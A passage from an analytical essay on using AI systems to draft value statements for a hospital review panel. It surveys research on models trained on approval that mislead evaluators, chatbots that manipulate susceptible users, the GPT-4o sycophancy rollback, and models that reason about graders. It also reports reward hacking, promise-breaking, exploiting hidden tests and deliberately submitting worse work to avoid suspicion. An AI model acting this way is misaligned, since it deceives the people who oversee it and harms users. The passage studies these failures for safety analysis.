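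Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. People would have to keep checking them as values change. An AI might also behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

Her objection seems right, and choosing among many drafts makes it stronger. In the model above, predicted and real approval correlate at 0.82, and the prediction error averages zero over all drafts, so a test on randomly chosen drafts would find no bias. Yet the machine overestimates the panel's approval of the draft it rates highest out of a million by 2.8 units, because it picked that draft partly for its error. A committee that meets only occasionally should spend its time on the proposals that the AI is about to adopt.

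But her check covers only the prediction error, E. Suppose E is always zero, so the predicted committee always agrees with the real one. The AI could then search a million drafts, and the real committee would give the winner exactly the rating predicted, even though that rating would still be about twice what the draft deserved. The draft is still a good one if the errors are better behaved than her argument or Steiner's can guarantee. But if the committee has forgotten to ask about emergencies, the search will find the draft that gains the most in rating by neglecting them, and the real committee will approve it.

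Steiner's point about manipulation has a similar limit. An AI that only predicts a committee's vote can't bribe or exhaust its members. But if a draft contains a misleading argument that would win them over, an accurate prediction will be that they approve the draft.

A prediction could improve on a real meeting by describing a better one, in which the members had a year to think and heard the arguments in several orders. An AI could then keep only the verdicts that stayed the same throughout, which is close to the robust account of values that Steiner wants. But nobody can check such a prediction by holding the meeting, and people would have to trust it most when it differed from a real committee's decision.

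## Models trained on human approval that mislead their evaluators

The Habermas Machine includes a ratifier model by design, but a developer who merely rewards a system for winning approval might end up with one unintentionally.

Manheim and Garrabrant discuss rewards of this kind under the name "cobra effect". In a story whose truth they doubt, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to kill them for the money, and India ended up with more cobras than before. In the formal version, the reward adds the overseer's measure to whatever the agent wanted already:

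new goal = old goal + U.

In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes a cause of the measure that the overseer had ignored, perhaps because that cause had never varied. For example, a proposer might discover that ratifiers give higher ratings after a compliment. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects more strongly for high scores, for instance by privately writing a thousand drafts and submitting the ones most likely to score well. This worsens regressional failure or causes extremal failure.

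### How rewarding approval could change a proposer

Suppose the hospital not only chooses among drafts but also trains its proposer on the panel's ratings. Each round of training makes drafts like the highly rated ones more likely and drafts like the others less likely, so the proposer picks up the panel's weaknesses along with its judgement. One well-documented weakness is that raters are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found this in a public set of human preference data, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

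"Old goal plus U" fits a cobra breeder better than it fits a language model, because the breeder knows about the bounty. Training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded drafts, which could be a habit, such as ending every draft with a reassuring sentence. It could also be a statistical model of the ratifiers that uses clues about who is judging to adapt the draft to what such people have approved before. Or the system might intend to deceive, in the sense that it internally represents a draft as flawed, expects the panel to miss the flaw, and submits the draft for that reason.

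Changing the judge while keeping the task the same should show whether the behavior is a habit or relies on a model of the judge, since a habit would not change with the judge. Establishing intent is harder, as it requires evidence that the system had the right answer available and passed it over because of what the judge would believe.

### Wrong answers that people accept

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training just described. The researchers used it to train one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then hired people to judge each model's outputs from before and after training, on 250 problems per task.

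On the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and see the model's choice with an argument for it. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them which version of the model they were judging.

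Wen and colleagues used substitutes for human scores during training because having people score every output would have cost too much. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on general comparisons of chatbots and one on earlier human judgements of the same task. For programming, they rewarded an output if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on two or three simple tests.

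| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the second row, evaluators' judgments ended up less accurate than chance. The evaluators were still making an effort, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training.

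The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently than the untrained model, which sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own simple tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

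### A failed replication

These results now need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task scored answers without access to the passage. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, which in roughly 87 per cent of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In their rerun, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

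They then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and enough text for both the model and its judge. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed near 50 per cent.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking in their simulation entirely to the missing text, but the choice of model evidently mattered too. In one run, they removed the text again but kept the newer model, and accuracy stayed near chance without falling, so they no longer counted the result as reward hacking. It might still count by the original standard, because Wen and colleagues were looking for approval that rises without a matching gain in correctness.

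The critics did not repeat the human study. They found that the training setup for programming cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, though it is based on ten students.

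*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say that cutting off text is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The first point is weak, since a developer who noticed the problem would fix it. The second is better, but their article should have explained this purpose instead of presenting the setup as ordinary training.

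For drafted values the flaw is instructive. A proposer can raise its approval by improving the principles or by improving the impression they make. Let q be the effort it spends on quality and z the effort it spends on impression, with q² + z² = 1, and suppose that

U = aq + bz,

where a is how well ratifiers detect quality and b is how strongly impressions sway them. Approval is highest when q = a/√(a² + b²). If a and b are equal, q is 0.71. If ratifiers detect quality only a fifth as well as they respond to impressions, q falls to 0.20, and if they can't detect it at all, it falls to zero. By withholding the passage from the reward model, Wen and colleagues had in effect set a to zero for their reading task, and Chandna and colleagues raised it. A hospital panel is somewhere in between, probably closer to zero for rules about rare emergencies than for rules about politeness.

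A habit could explain all of this. The models had no information about who would judge a particular answer, so they couldn't tailor it to the evaluator. A programming model that has learned to pass easy tests will pass the evaluators' easy tests too. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own programming model, it did little better than guessing. The model may have had no internal sign that its program was wrong, in which case it can't have meant to deceive anyone, or the probe may have tested for the wrong sign.

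### Singling out the users who can be swayed

Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier helped lead an experiment in which the model did have information about its judge. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with prior safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth, to simulate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

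In the experiment's four situations, simulated users told the chatbot about a problem such as gambling, asked whether to try something harmful, asked political questions, or asked it to book a ticket through a tool that always failed. When every user was easy to sway, the chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged gamblers, agreed with extreme political views and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

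In the more important test, which used the therapy-like conversations, only some users were easy to sway. Short profiles described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent people who gave good ratings to sound advice. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave almost everyone else appropriate advice.

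A chatbot might do this because its general training already links the word "gullible" with accepting bad advice. Williams and colleagues therefore ran further versions in which half the users were susceptible. In one, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned that only users who preferred red, not blue, rewarded encouragement, and it learned this faster than with the gullible profiles.

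In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could infer a user's type only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of the others. With equal numbers of each, about 79 per cent of the users it harmed were susceptible. If only 2 per cent of users had been susceptible and the rates had stayed the same, that share would have been 7 per cent. The rates would probably change, however, because the chatbot loses approval when it encourages the wrong person, and that mistake becomes more likely when susceptible users are rarer.

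These results are good evidence that the chatbot has a statistical ratifier model. Favourite colour has nothing to do with whether gambling is wise, so a chatbot that changes its advice with the colour must be using it as a sign of what the user will approve. The model may be as crude as a table with two entries, "encourage the reds" and "caution the blues". The results don't prove that the chatbot could work out what a new kind of user would like.

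The evidence for intent is weaker. Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always defended harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's message. It often included proposals to manipulate the user, supposedly for their benefit, and in rare cases it included openly harmful motives. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and do not treat it as a reliable record of how the chatbot reached its answer. If the hospital questioned such a system about its motives, the system would probably produce a sincere-sounding defence of the draft.

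Standard tests missed most of this. Scores for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often barely changed, and when 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety examples improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to stop the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Another remedy used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, which the second model was less likely to catch.

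No real people took part, and the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows how training can exploit a weakness but doesn't measure how common that weakness is. The researchers also point out that a chatbot can learn about its users but usually knows nothing about a paid annotator, so training on annotators' ratings can only exploit weaknesses that most annotators share. The same limit applies when a hospital shows one text to all twelve ratifiers. A chatbot that interviews each person and writes them a separate values card would have far more information to exploit, especially if the hospital trained it to raise the share of people who say they are satisfied.

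### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem arose with real users a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

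OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

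A shift in weights can have this effect even if no signal becomes less accurate. Suppose a flattering answer loses 3 points on the primary signal and gains 4 on the thumbs. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery costs the model 1.6 points. With equal weights it earns half a point, and training starts to favour it. (OpenAI has not published its weights, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.)

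Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it had seen that the model was not behaving as intended and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

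The trial with users was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. Whatever made people approve of flattery during training also made them approve of it in the trial. A hospital would have the same problem if it trained its proposer on the panel's ratings and then asked the same panel whether the proposer had improved.

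OpenAI's account is consistent with a model that habitually agrees with people, and nothing in it suggests that the model intended to deceive. Memory would have let the model adapt to each user. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### Evidence that newer models represent their graders

Preference training doesn't always make models less straightforward. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six public models, some trained only on example answers and others also on preferences, and found no significant difference between the two groups in how often they pretended to comply with a request. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and pretending to comply differs from defending a wrong answer.

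Recent work has looked more directly at whether models take their graders, usually automated processes that score a model's output, into account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task itself. They report on OpenAI's alignment blog that metagaming increased during part of the training of o3, a reasoning model, and of newer models. A comment in the discussion of *Metagaming matters* says that reasoning on ordinary coding tasks is often similarly "obsessed" with what the grader might check. A reply in the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical post about the transcripts, defends the study and says that successful cheating had remained very rare and that metagaming does no harm in itself.

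Written reasoning can be a poor guide to what a model will do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which implied that the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted, but never how a model should respond.

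Let p₁ be how often a model shows a behaviour when it believes the grader wants it and the leadership doesn't, and p₂ how often it does so when the preferences are reversed. The measure is

Δ = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)),

which is positive if the model sides with the grader.

In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A version of o3 from late in training broke it 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Δ is about 4.2, so the first belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by nearly 70. For an earlier version, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent, so Δ is about 0.75 and the odds roughly doubled. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

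The 87 per cent is close to the late version's rate before it had read any invented documents. Documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour, while documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty changed it greatly. The late version had apparently already been acting as if graders rewarded only the result.

The model used information about the grader to choose a different action, as a ratifier model does. Nobody had rewarded it for acting on its new beliefs, so neither a fixed habit nor a two-entry table like the one in the colour experiment can explain this. On average across 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader also grew during training on matters of pure style, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Preferences changed much less in conflicts between other parties, such as users and the leadership.

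The method has some weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues tested it on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, the users or the leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The growth over training was also uneven, with mixed results on two of the four main coding tests.

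The o3 versions also had no safety training, and the public never used them. A reader of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* noticed that the released o3 scored lower than these training versions on a related test, and concluded that safety training was probably why. The results are stronger evidence about what rewards can produce than about what developers release.

For later models, Højmark and colleagues cite the safety reports of the AI company Anthropic. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, which suggests that the model was using the representation to earn reward.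 Højmark and colleagues also describe an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

A few cases come close to showing intent to mislead. In one transcript, the late version of o3 planned to make the promise and break it, and its reasoning described this as explicit deception. However, Højmark and colleagues chose the transcript as a striking example, and the model had just absorbed the invented documents. They also cite an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos, in which a model that had gained unauthorised access to the right answers deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If the reasoning in these cases is a fair record, the models knowingly hid what their overseers would object to. But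 both were trying to finish a task or get away with cheating on one, and neither case shows a model trying to get bad values approved. Aims that did not come from training for approval are a separate matter.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns automated graders of code, so it doesn't show that a proposer trained on a panel's ratings would learn to model the panel's nurses and former patients. But it does mean we can't take confidence from the idea that a system can't have a ratifier model unless somebody builds one.

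### Tasks with answers, and values without them

Wen and colleagues chose tasks whose answers a computer could check. Each reading question had a reference answer, and each programming problem had an average of 34 tests. Without these checks, they would have had only human approval to measure, and training would have looked like a success.

Suppose half of the hospital proposer's drafts are sound, and its panel approves 80 per cent of sound drafts and 30 per cent of flawed ones. Overall approval is 55 per cent. Training the proposer on the panel's ratings raises this to 69 per cent. The increase could mean that 78 per cent of the drafts are now sound and the panel judges as well as before. It could also mean that half are still flawed and the panel now approves 58 per cent of those. The hospital cannot tell which happened because it has no correct answers to check the drafts against.

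The other studies also relied on facts that somebody could establish, such as whether a booking existed or whether a model had kept its promise not to use a forbidden tool. Whether software should give a prognosis before a doctor has spoken to the patient isn't a fact of this kind.

People produced the answers for the reading task too, with three to five untimed readers settling each one, so the contrast is less absolute than it looks. The hospital could likewise ask a few people to spend weeks on a sample of drafts and treat their verdicts as the answers. But the untimed readers could find what they needed in the passage, whereas people who think longer about prognoses may only become more certain while still disagreeing. They may also share the weakness that the proposer has learned to exploit. Wen and colleagues make this point about developers who check a model by reading a few of its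 outputs, and they include themselves among the people the model could fool.

The hospital could avoid creating the incentive by using its panel's votes only to choose among drafts, not to train the system that writes them. But it would still have to start from a language model, which the vendor has very likely already trained on other people's approval.

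## A truthful proposer with aims of its own

A proposer can aim at something other than good values even if nobody has rewarded it for winning approval. A vendor may build in a preference for rules that favour its own products, or training may leave a system with a goal that its makers never intended. Armstrong's hostile designer of siren worlds had such aims but could not lie about the worlds it showed. Truthfulness does little to protect ratifiers from such a proposer, even if the ratifiers reason perfectly.

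### Picking a measure after the ratifiers have picked theirs

The proposer with the favourite clause is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call "adversarial misalignment". It chose its own measure, the product W·X, after seeing that the panel rewarded charm in its ratings.

This measure helps the proposer pursue W only if someone selects among the drafts afterwards. Suppose quality V, the proposer's aim W and the rating error X are independent standard normal variables, and the proposer discards every draft for which W·X is negative. W still averages zero in the remaining pile, so an auditor checking for a bias towards the proposer's aim would find none. But W and X now have a correlation of 0.64. If the ratifiers then merely discard the lower-rated half, W averages 0.40 standard deviations above zero among the drafts they keep.

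The proposer's interference doesn't lower the quality of the drafts the ratifiers keep here. V averages 0.56 among those drafts with or without it, because W is unrelated to V. The ratifiers lose quality only if the proposer's aim competes with it, as when the favourite clause replaces a better rule.

The method also works only if the ratifiers make errors. Two models from economics show how a proposer can get its way even with a panel that makes none.

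### A test that misses three flaws

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether one person can gain by choosing what information a perfectly rational person receives. In their main example, a prosecutor chooses an investigation and must by law report its outcome in full. A judge who knows all this then decides whether to convict.

Suppose, using the same numbers, that 30 of every 100 drafts are good, and that the panel approves a draft if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. With no further information, the panel rejects every draft. The proposer wants as many approvals as possible. It can choose which test to run but can't misreport the result.

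Suppose also that each bad draft has one of seven flaws, with ten drafts for each flaw. The proposer picks a test that checks for four of the flaws. All 30 good drafts pass, and so do 30 of the 70 bad ones. The proposer tells the panel exactly which flaws the test covers and reports every result. A draft that passes has a one-half chance of being good, so the panel approves all 60.

| Information | Drafts approved | Bad drafts among them | Correct verdicts |
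|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The proposer's test | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The panel knows that half the drafts it approves are bad and that the proposer designed the test to win approvals, but it still has no reason to vote differently. It gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as if it had rejected every draft unread. Anyone who counted approvals would think the proposer had done twice as well as under full disclosure.

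A rational panel's beliefs after a test must average out to the probability it started with, but the test can spread them in any way that keeps that average. Here the panel becomes certain that 40 per cent of drafts are bad and gives each of the others a probability of one half of being good, so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. More generally, if a share p of drafts is good and the panel approves a draft only if its probability of being good is at least t, with p below t, the best test for the proposer wins approval for a share p/t of drafts.

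Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of the example hold widely. The panel is certain it is right when it rejects a draft, and indifferent between approving and rejecting when it approves one. If the panel were more confident when approving, the proposer could have gotten a few more bad drafts through.

Requiring the proposer to reveal everything it knows wouldn't help, because it never looked for the other three flaws and may not know which of the approved drafts contain them. It has withheld nothing, and it falls short of honesty only because it doesn't want the best values adopted.

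Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend the example to an AI system that advises a person on many yes-or-no questions at once and whose goal is to get as many yeses as possible. Their proof starts from the fact that with 100 drafts, of which 30 are good on average, approvals and correct verdicts can't add up to more than 130. Both the proposer's test (60 approvals + 70 correct verdicts) and full disclosure (30 + 100) reach that total, so each approval above 30 means one fewer correct verdict from the panel.

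If the drafts' qualities are independent, the panel gains nothing from a proposer that has chosen the best test for itself. If the qualities are related, the proposer may be unable to get its maximum on every draft, and the panel can gain some of what the proposer misses. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the panel would still get at most 85 verdicts right. They also give a case with six questions in which the person does 26 per cent better than with no information, and show that the improvement can never exceed 50 per cent.

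### When the test stops working

The proposer has to commit to the test. If it could report a pass whatever the result, the panel would ignore its reports and approve nothing. Suppose instead that the proposer knows the quality of every draft and can prove it, but is free to stay silent. A panel that knows this can treat silence as a bad sign, so the proposer proves that the 30 good drafts are good and gets only those approved.

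The proposer need not commit fully, however. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the proposer publicly chooses how much to learn and may then hide some of the results, provided the panel can verify whatever the proposer reveals. Kamenica (2019) thinks this equivalence may not matter much, because full commitment is usually closer to how real institutions work. The original paper gives clinical trial registration as one example, where researchers must publish their design before they enrol anyone. A hospital might well require its proposer to register tests in the same way, to prevent it from distorting the results. That would be sensible, but registration would also give the proposer the commitment it needs.

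The example also assumes that the panel knows how many drafts are good. If the panel thinks 40 in 100 are good when only 30 are, the proposer can use a test that passes two-thirds of the bad ones. The panel then approves about 77 drafts and gets only 53 verdicts right, which is worse than having no test. If it thinks only 20 are good, the test can pass no more than a quarter of the bad ones, and the panel gets 82 or 83 verdicts right. A panel that is too suspicious therefore does better than one with accurate beliefs. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuasion between parties who start with different beliefs.

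The panel must also understand the test. Suppose it assumes that any test catches nine bad drafts in ten, but the proposer uses a test that catches none. The panel then approves all 100 drafts and gets 30 right. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that people who are systematically harmed by persuasion are probably not fully rational. A panel that had accurate beliefs and understood the test could do no worse than it would with no information.

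Finally, the proposer has to know how sure the panel needs to be that a draft is good. Suppose the proposer thinks the panel is equally likely to require a probability of 0.5 or 0.75. The test for four flaws gets 60 approvals from the lenient panel and none from the strict one, for an average of 30. A test for six flaws passes 40 drafts, three-quarters of them good, and either panel would approve them all. The proposer therefore chooses the better test, and the panel gets 90 verdicts right. A lenient panel can benefit from keeping its standard private, because the proposer has to allow for the possibility that it is strict.

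It is less clear that the hospital should look for a proposer whose aims are closer to its own. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a politician wants to adopt the policy ω that is best for society, which lies between 0 and 1. A lobbyist who pays for a study of ω would prefer the policy

αω + (1 − α)ω*,

where ω* is a fixed point above 1. If α is more than one half, the lobbyist does best by revealing everything, and if α is less than one half, by revealing nothing. The value of ω* makes no difference. Similarly, a vendor whose ideal rules are far from what patients need may disclose everything if those ideals respond strongly to the facts. One with more moderate wishes that hardly depend on the facts may disclose nothing.

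### Take it or leave it

A proposer that controls which draft comes to a vote can also get its way when the panel knows everything about the drafts. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled local referendums on public spending. An official proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law applies. The official knows the voters' preferences and wants the largest budget that will pass. Romer and Rosenthal point out that an official like this, such as a school superintendent, may sincerely believe that the community needs the money.

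Suppose drafts for the hospital differ only in how much the software volunteers about a prognosis. The panel's ideal is 0 on this scale, and it prefers whatever is closer to 0. The fallback is current practice, at −4, which tells patients too little. The proposer's ideal is 10. If the panel votes yes when indifferent, it will accept anything from −4 to 4, so the proposer submits a draft at 4 and the panel approves it. The rule has moved eight units towards the proposer's ideal without getting any closer to the panel's.

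An honest proposer that shared the panel's aim could use the same knowledge to propose 0. The panel would vote yes in both cases, because a yes means only that it finds the draft no worse than the fallback.

A worse fallback gives the self-interested proposer more room:

| Fallback | Rule after the vote | Panel's distance from its ideal before | Panel's distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (no new draft) | 3 | 3 |
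| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| −12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

In the first row, current practice suits the proposer better than anything the panel would prefer, so the proposer submits nothing. In the last row, the panel would accept a draft at 12, but the proposer goes only as far as its own ideal.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may be better off if an official can raise some taxes without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then leaves a modest budget rather than none. They were sceptical of "zero-base budgeting", in which every programme has to justify its whole budget afresh, because an essential agency might use the threat of a zero budget to win a larger one. In their example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, and the worse the bridge is, the more spending the voters approve. If the bridge is bad enough, they approve a sum that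 every one of them would like to reduce.

Romer and Rosenthal also suggested a test, which they had not yet carried out. In Oregon, the fallback budget of a school district depended on a base related to its spending in 1916, which varied widely between districts. Districts with a low base should therefore spend more today, other things being equal.

By the same reasoning, a hospital should keep last year's principles as the fallback if its panel rejects the draft, rather than tell the panel that the software will then go live without any principles. It should also be careful if the proposer already runs the existing software. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the fallback and the official can't change it. A proposer that could make current practice worse would have a reason to do so, and the panel might then end up worse off than with no proposer at all.

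As with the test, the proposer has to know what the panel will accept. Suppose it knows only that the panel's ideal is somewhere between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The highest draft the panel would accept is then somewhere between 2 and 6. A proposal of 4 would fail half the time and leave the rule at −4, for an average of 0. A proposal of 2 would always pass, so the proposer would choose 2. If the panel's ideal is 0, the rule ends up 2 away from it, rather than the 4 it would have been if the proposer had known the ideal.

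This protection weakens if the proposer can try again after a rejection, because it learns something about the panel from the rejection. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to uncertain turnout and to officials who can exploit a sequence of elections.

### Competing proposers

Inviting more proposers, an obvious reply to both models, helps when a rival opposes the first proposer's aims but may not when it shares them. Suppose a rival wants as few drafts approved as possible. After the first proposer's test has passed 60 drafts, the rival can test them for the three remaining flaws and expose the 30 bad ones, so the panel gets every verdict right. If the rival wants approvals, as the first proposer does, it has no reason to run the extra tests. Both can use the same test for four flaws, and the panel again gets only 70 verdicts right.

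The same is true of the choice of rule. Suppose the rival's ideal is −10 and the panel can choose between both drafts and the fallback. When the first proposer submits 4, the rival can submit −3, which the panel prefers. The first can answer with 2, and so on until one of them reaches 0. A rival whose ideal is also 10 would leave the draft at 4, unless it cared more about winning than about the rule. In Romer and Rosenthal's competitive benchmark, the rivals do care more about winning, because they are two candidates for office.

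*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for competition to work. Several AI providers, each with its own aims, commit to a way of conversing with a user, who then acts on what she learns. The condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, comes within ε of the user's own utility for every action and every state of the world. No provider has to share her aims. In the paper's example, a doctor consults several medical AI systems, each favouring one company's drugs. The biases cancel out, so the average of the systems' aims is what the doctor wants.

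If everyone's loss is the squared distance between their ideal and the rule a, the two proposers with ideals of 10 and −10 meet the condition exactly. The average of their utilities, −(a − 10)² and −(a + 10)², is −a² − 100, which is the panel's utility minus a constant. If both proposers have an ideal of 10, no weighted average of their utilities comes close to the panel's.

The proof uses the fact that any one provider could switch to telling the user everything she needs to choose well, and that she would then act the same way whichever provider told her. In equilibrium no provider would gain by switching, so each does at least as well as it would under full disclosure. The weighted average of their utilities is therefore also at least as high as it would be under full disclosure. If that average matches the user's utility to within ε, she loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly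 aligned adviser.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The rival who wants every draft rejected doesn't meet it, because wanting approval and wanting rejection average out to indifference, and the panel is not indifferent. That case is closer to an earlier result by Ravindran and Cui, which Collina and colleagues summarize. Proposers with exactly opposed interests reveal everything, but typically only if every state of the world calls for a different action. A choice between approving and rejecting meets this requirement when drafts are either good or bad, but not when the panel needs to know how a draft is bad.

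Collina and colleagues also consider a user who evaluates all the providers and then uses only the best one. If the condition on the average holds, she does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider. This result doesn't require the further assumptions about information that their other results do. The approach would suit a hospital that wants to sign a single contract.

Whether real AI systems meet the condition is an empirical question. Collina and colleagues had a language model with a handwritten prompt stand in for a person and judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. They reworded the prompt 100 times to make 100 imperfect copies. The best weighted average of the copies matched the original much better than any single copy did. But random rewordings are likely to err in different directions, which is when averaging works best. In a more realistic test on opinion surveys, a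 weighted average of language models' answers was again closer to people's answers than any single model's answers were. Neither result rules out errors that all the models share. If every vendor trains its system to please customers, for example, no weighting will remove that aim.

The theorem also assumes that the proposers have already reached an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof by Hossain and colleagues that even finding one proposer's best reply to the others is, in general, computationally intractable. Real proposers may therefore compete without reaching the outcome that the theorem guarantees.

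### The right to amend

If the panel can amend a draft before the final vote, the proposer at 10 loses most of its power. One member can move to replace 4 with 3, another can move to replace 3 with 2, and the panel will approve each change until the draft reaches 0. This doesn't require a second proposer, but the members have to know what they want and be able to write it down, and drafts have to differ along a single line, so that every change is clearly an improvement or not.

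Statements of values usually differ in several ways at once, and then the order of the votes can decide the result. Suppose three members rank three versions of a rule as follows:

- The nurse prefers A to B and B to C.
- The former patient prefers B to C and C to A.
- The patient's daughter prefers C to A and A to B.

Majorities of the panel prefer version A to B, B to C and C to A. If the panel first votes between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, the final winner is B, and if it starts with A and B, the final winner is C. A proposer that sets the order can therefore get whichever version it likes, even if the panel's members wrote all three.

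*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that controlling the agenda can be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but that nobody yet knew the limits of those circumstances. Romer and Rosenthal noticed that open competition may never settle on a winner, whereas a take-it-or-leave-it vote always produces a decision.

Amendment does little about the proposer's test, since members can't remove a flaw that they don't know is there.

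### Letting the panel choose the tests

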